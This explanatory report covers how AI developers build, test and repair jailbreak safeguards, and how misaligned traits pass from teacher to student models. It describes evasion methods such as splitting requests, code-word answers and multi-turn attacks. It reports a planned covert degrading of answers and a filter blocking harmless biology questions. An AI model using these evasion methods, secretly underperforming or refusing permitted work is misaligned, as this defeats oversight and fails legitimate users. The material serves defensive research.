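An input classifier reads only the prompt and an output classifier reads only the answer, and attackers have exploited this separation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two classes of attack that worked. Reconstruction attacks scatter pieces of a forbidden request through a long harmless text, so that the input classifier finds nothing to block. Output obfuscation attacks get the model to answer in disguised terms. If the prompt uses "cake" as code for a forged ticket, for example, the output classifier sees only harmless instructions for icing a cake.

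Such disguises make the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks of this kind. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get a poor answer. But one attack lowered the score much less than the other, so someone could well find an attack that lowers it even less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then checks the answer in the context of the prompt after each batch of tokens. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier already did this well.

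Another bug bounty compared the systems by challenging participants to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Participants found four jailbreaks against the separate classifiers that got answers to all eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's, and reported an average of 27 hours' work. They found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. However, the new design needed 50% more computation, mainly because a larger model had to read the answers as well as the prompts.

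### The cost of a two-stage system

Almost all traffic is harmless, so running an expensive classifier on every word is wasteful. A two-stage system, or cascade, runs a cheap classifier on everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. If the cheap classifier costs $c_1$ per exchange, the better one costs $c_2$, and a share $f$ of exchanges goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

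$$c = c_1 + f c_2.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the first classifier uses $c_1 = 1$ unit of compute, the better one uses $c_2 = 10$, and the first passes on a fraction $f = 0.1$ of the traffic. The average compute is then $1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2$, a fifth of what the better classifier would use alone. If the first classifier passed on half of the traffic, the average would rise to 6.

The cheap first classifier can have a fairly low threshold for flagging exchanges because it doesn't block anything. A harmless question that it flags still gets an answer if the second classifier clears it, but a harmful exchange that it misses never reaches the second. If the first classifier flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those (again, invented figures), the system catches $0.98 \times 0.95 \approx 93\%$. Raising the first threshold saves money by sending fewer exchanges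 to the second classifier, but it lowers the 98%.

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade whose first stage cost about a third as much as its second and passed on about 10% of traffic. By the formula, the first stage's share of the total should be

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 0.1 \times 1} \approx 77\%,$$

which is the share they report. The whole system needed 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Much of that came from elsewhere, since the updated second-stage model was three times cheaper even without a first stage.

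The cascade held up about as well as the exchange classifier in the bug bounty, where no single jailbreak got fully detailed answers to all the questions. But experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty result therefore depends on who entered as well as on the filter.

OpenAI also screens in two stages. Cunningham and colleagues describe its first stage as a filter for sensitive topics, such as biology, whereas Anthropic's first stage detects attempts to get harmful content. A topic filter seems harder to evade, but it also has to send harmless biology questions, such as those from students, to the second stage.

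### Linear probes on activations

With 77% of the cost in the first stage, the next saving had to come from there. A guarded model computes activations for every token anyway, and a linear probe can estimate from them whether an exchange is harmful. Let $\psi_t$ be the list of activations at token $t$, taken from all of the model's layers. The probe's raw score and the corresponding probability of harm are

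$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}.$$

Training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. Suppose there are only two activations, with $W = (1.5, -0.5)$ and $b = -1$. Activations of $(2, 1)$ give a score of $3 - 0.5 - 1 = 1.5$ and a probability of about 0.82, while $(0.5, 1)$ gives a score of $-0.75$ and a probability of about 0.32.

This takes a few hundred thousand arithmetic operations per token for a fairly large model. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token.

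A plain probe is too jumpy to use on a stream of text, because one odd token can push it over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

They used $M = 16$. In a shorter example with $M = 4$, raw scores of −2, −2, 4 and −2 average −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.38, so the answer continues even though the score of 4 alone corresponds to 0.98. Scores of 2, 3, 4 and 3 average 3, a probability of 0.95, and the system would act. In live use, they replaced this average with a running average that needs only one stored number.

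They also changed the loss. The training labels describe whole exchanges, so a harmful exchange carries the label "harmful" from its first word, even if it opens with a polite question about the weather. Ordinary training would penalize the probe for calling that opening harmless, although it is. Their loss gives each position the weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

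where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. Suppose a harmful exchange has just two positions, with a score of −3 at the opening and 3 at the dangerous part. With $\tau = 1$, the opening gets a weight of about 0.0025 and the dangerous part about 0.9975, so the probe pays almost nothing for its correct judgement of the opening. In a harmless exchange, the same weights concentrate the penalty on any false alarm. That suits a system in which one alarm ends the answer.

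On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier bounties, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe raised more false alarms on harmless science questions. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's worked better than using either alone or combining two classifiers, because the probe and the classifier made different mistakes. The researchers chose the best weights for the average using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, though equal weights did almost as well.

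None of the recorded attacks were designed to fool a probe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. A finding by Arditi and colleagues casts some doubt on this: text from automated searches suppresses the refusal direction, which is also a manipulation of activations. However, an attacker on a hosted service has a harder task than those researchers did, because an attacker without the weights learns only whether the system blocked them.

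### The production version

The final system runs a probe on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier. The decision on those exchanges uses a weighted average of the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Since the probe takes almost no compute, $c$ is now roughly $0.055\,c_2$. The earlier cascade used $(1/3 + 0.1)\,c_2$, about 7.9 times as much, and Cunningham and colleagues report a reduction of about eight times. The table compares all four of their systems. An attack is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

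| System | Relative computation | High-risk attacks found | Queries by attackers | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The most convincing result is that the last system needs about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

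The ranking by robustness is less certain. The three newer systems had one, two and five high-risk attacks, and chance could easily explain differences that small. There is stronger evidence that the three as a group are more robust than the oldest system, because they had eight high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries and the oldest system's rate would have produced about 19. However, Anthropic changed the prizes and half of the questions along the way, which could also have affected the results.

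Participants spent about 1,700 hours on the final system. None of them got all eight questions answered in even half detail. The one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to find, must have drawn answers to six or seven questions. If it was seven, the attack would count as a universal jailbreak under FAR.AI's definition.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system judged real traffic in the background. That is about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table, which the same team measured on its own version of the older design. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, but that is relative to the first study's 0.38%, which was measured with a different filter on a small sample. After the last big reduction in computation, the system refused slightly more than the two versions before it.

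### Fable 5's safety margin and fallback

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and was no longer sure that blocking a narrow list of weapons questions was enough, so at launch the filter caught almost all biology questions.

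A safety margin this wide also helps against disguised requests. Suppose a dangerous request normally scores 0.9 on a classifier, but a good disguise lowers this to 0.5. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 would catch the disguised request, along with every innocent question that scores between 0.4 and 0.7. The wider the margin, the more an attacker has to distort a request to get through. Anthropic says it could have held the model back until the classifiers were more precise, but this would have delayed everybody else's access by weeks or months.

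To make the margin less disruptive, Anthropic used a fallback, sending blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5, and the user got a notice. The weaker model may answer an ordinary question just as well, and a criminal gets only what that model can do. The fallback relies on the weaker model being considerably less dangerous in the subject of the blocked request, and Opus also has its own safeguards.

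Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, but this is an average, and the rate in any particular profession could be very different. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis found fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Another testing company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

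Biologists immediately noticed the filter flagging harmless requests. *It blocked us at 'hello'* quotes Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complaining that it treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though it no longer did later that week. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Silicon Canals. In July, after Fable 5 had returned from a suspension, the newsletter writer mattsbiodefense (2026), in *Five Things*, still could not get it to do anything remotely related to biology, including interpreting some laboratory measurements.

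Most of these complaints describe a filter working roughly as Anthropic intended. A better classifier would not have helped much while the boundary covered nearly the whole subject. Other blocks may have had causes that users couldn't see. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Something the user never typed can therefore trigger a fallback, even when their message is harmless.

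For one category, requests about building leading language models, Anthropic originally planned to have Fable 5 give subtly worse answers without telling the user. Critics objected that nobody could trust a test of such a model, and Anthropic switched to a visible fallback within days, according to Understanding AI. Secrecy can help security, because attackers who see a notice know that they have hit the filter and should try another wording. But it also keeps honest users from knowing whether a bad answer was made worse on purpose.

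### The August 2026 rewrite

On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower classifier. Over several weeks, the company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

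The change mainly helps students, doctors and people with everyday questions, such as what a laboratory result means. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to another model, now Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development because legitimate and dangerous versions of this work can be nearly identical. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic checks who these researchers are and gives approved ones access with looser safeguards.

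Later evidence suggests that the improvement for ordinary users was real. By September, Anthropic listed biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. It was confident enough to start charging for biology requests that the filter blocks before the model writes anything, so that probing the filter for weaknesses would be more expensive.

Anthropic reported much less about harmful requests. It said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. It did not report what share of harmful requests the classifier caught before and after the change, or how long it now took to find a jailbreak. The June launch announcement had described extensive jailbreak testing of the cybersecurity classifiers but gave no comparable results for biology.

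The 85% figure can't fill this gap. A developer can reduce fallbacks by training a classifier to separate harmless from harmful requests more accurately, which need not let more harmful ones through, or by raising the threshold, which gives up part of the safety margin. Anthropic says the classifier became better at subtle distinctions, and its account also shows the boundary moving towards the dangerous end, which suggests that it did some of both. Plain harmful requests probably still score far above the new boundary. Disguised ones are the main concern, because the margin existed to catch them. Measuring the effect on those would take a new round of adaptive attacks against the rewritten classifier.

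## Testing the whole system and repairing it after a breach

A request may pass through an input filter, a model trained to refuse, a monitor on the model's reasoning or activations, and an output filter. An attacker faces all of these layers together, so the developer has to test them together. The developer also has to test each layer with the others switched off, because one layer can block an attack that another should have caught, and the failure then goes unnoticed.

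SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on several versions of the model, including one with all its safeguards and one without the biology classifiers. One benchmark consisted of requests for help getting dangerous DNA orders past manufacturers' screening. The version with all safeguards refused every request. The version without the classifiers refused only 2.1%, although earlier OpenAI models had refused 100% under the same conditions. Testing only the version with all safeguards could not have revealed this drop.

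SecureBio received the model on 26 October 2026 and reported preliminary findings four days later. On 6 November OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request on this benchmark, even without the classifiers. The public release followed on 17 November. A perfect score on the benchmark that revealed the fault is weaker evidence of a fix than a good score on new requests would be, but the repair took only about a week.

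Suppose a jailbreak gets past the classifiers 5% of the time, and the model complies with 5% of the requests that reach it. If the two layers fail independently, the attack succeeds

$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$$

of the time. If the model refuses only 2.1% of what reaches it, the rate is $0.05 \times 0.979 \approx 4.9\%$, about 20 times as high. Real layers are probably less independent than this, since one disguise may fool both. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked a request can also work on the layers one at a time.

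### What each kind of test can show

A fixed attack set is a stored collection of requests and jailbreaks that a program can run on every new version of a system. It takes little work to run and can be repeated exactly, so it is good for comparing versions and catching old faults that return. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports that a jailbreak posted on social media for the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Running a collection of public jailbreaks before the release would have caught this fault.

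The contents of the test set matter a great deal. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models with single prompts and with attacks spread over a conversation. GPT-5.4's attack success rate was 2.74% on single prompts and 24.68% in conversations, and the two tests ranked the models differently. According to Cisco, where both researchers work, the test set had 30,090 single prompts, divided equally among 15 models, and 6,986 attacks within 1,456 conversations. A developer who tested only the single prompts would have gotten the wrong impression of how well the models resist attacks, despite the large sample.

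Fixed test sets can't show how a system handles an attack nobody has thought of yet, so developers use red teaming, in which people attack the system to find its weaknesses. Skilled red-teamers adapt to the defence, so they can prove that a jailbreak exists and roughly estimate how much work it takes to find.

Attackers can also divide a dangerous project into small, innocent-looking tasks and submit them separately. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built tests of this strategy in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation*. A grader that scores each answer on its own would find nothing wrong, so both the defence and the test need to consider a user's requests together.

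Outside evaluators have less incentive than the developer to accept a good result, and they can apply the same test to competing companies. They are most useful when they get versions of the system with some safeguards removed, as SecureBio did.

Bug bounties add variety to the attacks tested. Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long contest with the UK AI Security Institute in which participants tried to make AI agents misbehave in 44 specified ways. They made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times. Prizes totaled $171,800, or less than $3 per success, though many successes probably repeated the same few techniques. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company's new contest offers $300,000. A bounty reveals only the attacks that entrants are willing to try and disclose for the money, and someone with a valuable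 jailbreak may prefer to keep it.

It makes sense to run the cheap tests first, so that experts don't spend their time finding what a program could have found:

| When | Test | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every change | Fixed attack set, on each layer and on the whole system | Finding old faults and comparing versions | Misses new attacks |
| Once the fixed set finds little | Adaptive attacks by the developer's own experts | Finding new classes of attack | Depends on the team's skill and time |
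| Before release, with time left for repairs | Outside evaluators | Checking the developer's conclusions | Depends on the access they get |
| Before release if possible, and afterwards | Bug bounty | Reaching attackers with unusual ideas | Depends on the prize and who enters |

### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard is a very large fixed attack set. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, broke down jailbreaks, mostly public ones, into 67 building blocks. Each attack needs one of 23 core strategies to carry the harmful request. It can also include additions such as a persona or a false claim of authority, one change of format, and a prepared follow-up message. The blocks form more than 100 million combinations, of which the researchers tested 1,000 random ones and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

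The researchers used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Running every attack on every request for four models would have taken about 2.2 million queries, so they tested in three rounds. To reach the last round, an attack had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. It counted as universal for that domain if it then succeeded on at least 75% of all 72 requests.

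The first round eliminates weak attacks cheaply. An attack that works on a share $p$ of requests passes with probability

$$\sum_{k=4}^{8}\binom{8}{k}p^k(1-p)^{8-k}.$$

This is about 0.5% for an attack that works on 10% of requests and about 97% for one that works on 75%.

In the table, an attack counts as universal if it met the 75% standard in at least one domain:

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
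|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

An expert's attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. The expert's attacks mostly exploited the same weak points as the random ones, but more effectively. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the success rates of the two kinds of attack had a rank correlation of 0.93.

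The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 is the average amount spent per jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes it as enough to draw harmful information from the model in every domain tested, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. They also estimated what an attacker would spend to find and confirm a single universal jailbreak in a chosen domain, correcting for near-duplicate attacks. Outside biology, these estimates were higher, at $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, but almost anyone could still afford them.

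The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. If a share $p$ of all possible attacks were universal, the chance of finding none among 1,000 random ones would be $(1-p)^{1000}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%, so the researchers can be 95% confident that the true share is no higher. An attacker choosing at random would then expect to test at least about 330 attacks to find a universal one. The same bound applies to Grok and Gemini in biology, where the search also found no universal attacks. The bound therefore reflects the size of the search and can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

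Timm and colleagues also sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak and recorded how many each service blocked before the model wrote anything. The results suggest that filters made a big difference. All four services blocked at least 80% of the biology requests, and biology was the only domain in which no model had a universal jailbreak. Gemini's service blocked almost nothing in the other four domains. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked at most about 20% of the chemical, nuclear and explosives requests, but the system still withstood every attack, so its other layers must have worked well.

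Fable 5's service blocked 100% of the requests in all five domains. The leaderboard has no harmless requests, so it doesn't show how often the service would block those.

The automatic graders agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 answers. They missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the reported number of universal jailbreaks is more likely too low than too high. The graders did not check whether the dangerous instructions were correct. More importantly, all the attacks were prepared in advance. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave explains that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test, since it leaves out attackers who read a refusal, adjust the prompt and try again. FAR.AI calls it a minimum standard. A system that fails is very likely weak, but passing is only modest evidence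 that a system is strong.

### Expert hours and success per attempt

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses experts who adapt their attacks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers tests that began in November 2023. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but finding them took experts increasingly long for certain models and kinds of request. In the report's main example, which compares two models released six months apart, the time rose about 40-fold. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

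A 40-fold increase is a real achievement, but several hours is still less than most people's working week. The figure also compares only two models, and progress elsewhere was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes two years of this testing with most of the leading developers and credits the gains to deliberate engineering effort, not to smarter models. The leaderboard supports this view, since four of the most advanced models of July 2026 differed greatly in how easy they were to break. UK AISI has continued to work directly with developers, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft that includes testing safeguards.

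Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt succeeds. Its tracker covers 54 models on chemical and biological weapons, using single prompts and longer conversations. The company collects attacks through its public contests and keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Gray Swan gives these figures for three models released in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
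|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The range is wider in the company's November contest, where 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

The three measures can't be converted into one because they measure different things. Suppose testers try each of 100 attacks on each of 100 requests against two systems, and succeed 140 times on each system, a rate of 1.4%. On the first system, one attack works on all 100 requests and another works on 40. On the second, no attack works on more than two requests. Only the first system has a universal jailbreak, yet Gray Swan's measure would be the same for both.

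Dollars can't be converted into hours of expert work either. FAR.AI's prices cover queries by someone who already has its software, but not the labour of building it. UK AISI counts the time of specialists, who may think of attacks that the software can't produce. An expert might need more or less than 140 hours to break Fable 5, even though $14,000 would pay for 140 hours of expert work at $100 an hour.

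The three organisations also tested different systems at different times, so UK AISI's success against every system it tested doesn't contradict FAR.AI's failure against two. A buyer can compare models within each test, and a developer should treat a bad result on any test as a fault to repair.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws through prompting and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

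After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. The controls required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributes the restrictions to the jailbreak. Concern about it was justified. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public. Within three days of release, someone had bypassed them. Nobody could tell from a few examples what else the method would work on, and there was no agreed scale for judging the jailbreak's severity.

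Anthropic objected that the jailbreak had revealed nothing special, since Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws in its tests. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic considers such work routine defense, which Fable 5 blocked only because of its wide safety margin.

This argument is strong for the examples in the report. Suspending Fable 5 did little to keep attackers from getting this help, since they could get it elsewhere, and it took the model away from legitimate users. The comparison is weaker evidence of what else the technique might have unlocked. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the company had an interest in that conclusion. There is some independent support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),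 a US government body that tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that both were extremely strong.

A brief restriction therefore seems defensible given what the government knew on 12 June, but less so once the comparison with weaker models was available. The controls lasted until 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### Repairing a breach

To begin the repair, reviewers should confirm the report by repeating the attack many times on the live system. They should also find out which layers failed and try the same technique on other requests in the domain. A technique that works on one of 30 requests needs a different response from one that works on 25 of them. Anthropic spent about two weeks examining the evidence with Amazon, the government and others.

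The next step is to grade the jailbreak's severity. The most useful part of grading is testing weaker models, which shows how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers already have. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic proposes to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. This is sensible because a crude block on a whole subject can limit the harm while engineers build a more precise one.

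Anthropic patched Fable 5 by training a new safety classifier on the behaviour described in the report. The classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests instead.

Retesting has to look beyond this figure, which covers one specific technique. If 1% of attempts got through independently, 100 attempts would give an attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success. The real risk is probably much lower, because Anthropic says that in the few remaining cases the model may give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. However, an attacker would reword the technique or combine it with others, so the retest should do the same. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each discovered jailbreak into a reusable template for future tests, which makes this easier. They tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after the repair, and none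 of their 1,500 combinations was universal in any domain, including cyber. This gives some reassurance about the repaired system, although they weren't targeting the new classifier.

The last step is to measure how the patch affects other users. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Even small increases matter to people who use a model all day. If a patch wrongly blocked an extra 0.2% of coding requests, a programmer who sent 200 a day would be blocked about twice more each work week. Five such patches could cause two extra interruptions a day. A developer should therefore test the same harmless requests before and after each patch, and later try to replace several narrow patches with one better classifier.

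This monitoring has to continue after release because launch-day scores can become outdated. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests with 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. Most models' results stayed flat between 6 October and 5 November 2026, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%.

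The procedure depends on hearing about a jailbreak early. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also began setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

### How the layers and the response fit together

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, groups current safeguards into three levels. Data filtering and post-training change the model, monitoring and access control govern its use, and pre-release evaluations help developers decide whether and how to offer it.

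OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, arranges its layers by stage of development and release instead. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. When its staff start using a model, the company tests the model's alignment and watches its behaviour closely. Once the public can use the model, the company adds protection against large-scale misuse. Defences across these stages include training the model to behave well, blocking harmful activity and monitoring for what gets past the blocks. The document also covers incident response and disclosure for the failures that remain.

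日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that, at the research stage, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Monitoring and shutdown back up the isolation by detecting its failure and limiting the damage.

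The same sequence applies to a jailbreak of a public service, but the response is harder. A developer can stop a research job without affecting customers, whereas shutting down a public model cuts off everyone who relies on it, as happened with Fable 5. The 35-second limit therefore doesn't show how fast OpenAI could repair a jailbreak in ChatGPT. Speed still matters, because a jailbreak can spread quickly once it is public. If people used one successfully 1,000 times an hour, they would get 6,000 harmful answers before a repair that took six hours, and 336,000 before one that took two weeks.

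Disclosure lets other people check the repair and look for the same fault in their own systems. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 with six reports, sets out how the company will investigate and publish cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. It covers misalignment, not jailbreaks by users. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that government experts can test them independently.

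## What a student model takes over from its teacher

Distillation can make a student model less safe by passing on a fault from its teacher or by removing a safeguard the student already had, such as the habit of refusing dangerous requests. Even training on a well-behaved teacher's answers can make the student less likely to refuse them.

Developers usually try to keep a teacher's faults out of the student by filtering the teacher's output before the student trains on it. Research on subliminal learning shows that this can fail even when a reader could find no trace of the faults in the remaining text.

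### Owls, numbers and malicious answers

In their main experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only responses made up of numbers in a strict format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. This student named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than the original model did, and more often than a control student trained on numbers from the model without the owl instruction. Training on numbers alone therefore can't explain the change. The effect also appeared with other animals, with trees, and with computer code in place of numbers.

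A more worrying version used a misaligned teacher, a model the researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. Students trained on its number lists gave more malicious answers to ordinary questions, even though the filter had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only what was correct and looked harmless. The student still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

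Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects the filter missed something. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones came from a teacher with the trait.

Changing the student gives better evidence that the numbers don't contain an ordinary hint about owls. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 one, though any capable model should be able to pick up such a hint. Cloud and colleagues also found that traits did not pass between the three sizes of GPT-4.1, even though all three split text into tokens the same way. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably started from the same saved parameters.

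Some traits did not transfer at all. The team tried and failed to pass on a tendency to seek wealth.

### Why a small step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students with the same starting parameters. The proof is short when the student trains on squared error.

Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters, and let $f(x;\theta)$ be the raw scores that a model with parameters $\theta$ computes for input $x$. The teacher takes one small gradient step, of size $\varepsilon$, to reduce some loss $L$. This could be the loss on the sentence "My favourite animal is the owl". The teacher's parameters change by

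$$\Delta_T = -\varepsilon\,\nabla L(\theta_0).$$

The student starts from $\theta_0$ and trains to match the teacher's scores on a different input $x$, such as a list of numbers. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the scores on $x$ with respect to the parameters, taken at $\theta_0$. Because the teacher's step was small, its scores on $x$ differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. The student's loss is half the squared length of this difference, so a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes its parameters by

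$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. It moves partly along it whenever that change affects the scores on $x$ at all. The effect on the teacher's original loss is, to a first approximation,

$$\nabla L(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta_S = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \le 0.$$

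The student therefore gets slightly better at predicting the owl sentence without ever seeing it, whatever $x$ is about.

Suppose a model has two parameters and one score. Owl training moves the teacher by $(0.3, 0.1)$, and the derivatives of the score on a list of numbers are $(1, -2)$. The teacher's score changes by $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the student moves by $(0.01, -0.02)$. Its second parameter moves away from the teacher's, but the student still ends up slightly closer overall, at a distance of 0.314 instead of 0.316. With $\eta = 1$, the student would overshoot and end up farther away, at 0.361, so the steps have to be small.

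The experiments with language models did not meet several of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem covers a single training step by each model, and real training takes thousands. It assumes the student trains on the teacher's full scores, whereas the owl student trained only on sampled numbers. It also assumes nobody filters the outputs. The shared starting point matters because the result depends on the same $J$ appearing twice. If the two models start from different parameters, their derivatives differ, and most of the gap between their scores is unrelated to owls.

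The theorem also sets no minimum for the size of the effect. A reader of the team's post objected that the theorem would allow the student to move almost at right angles to the teacher's change. Cloud and colleagues defended the theorem as informative but agreed that they would not have predicted their findings from it alone.

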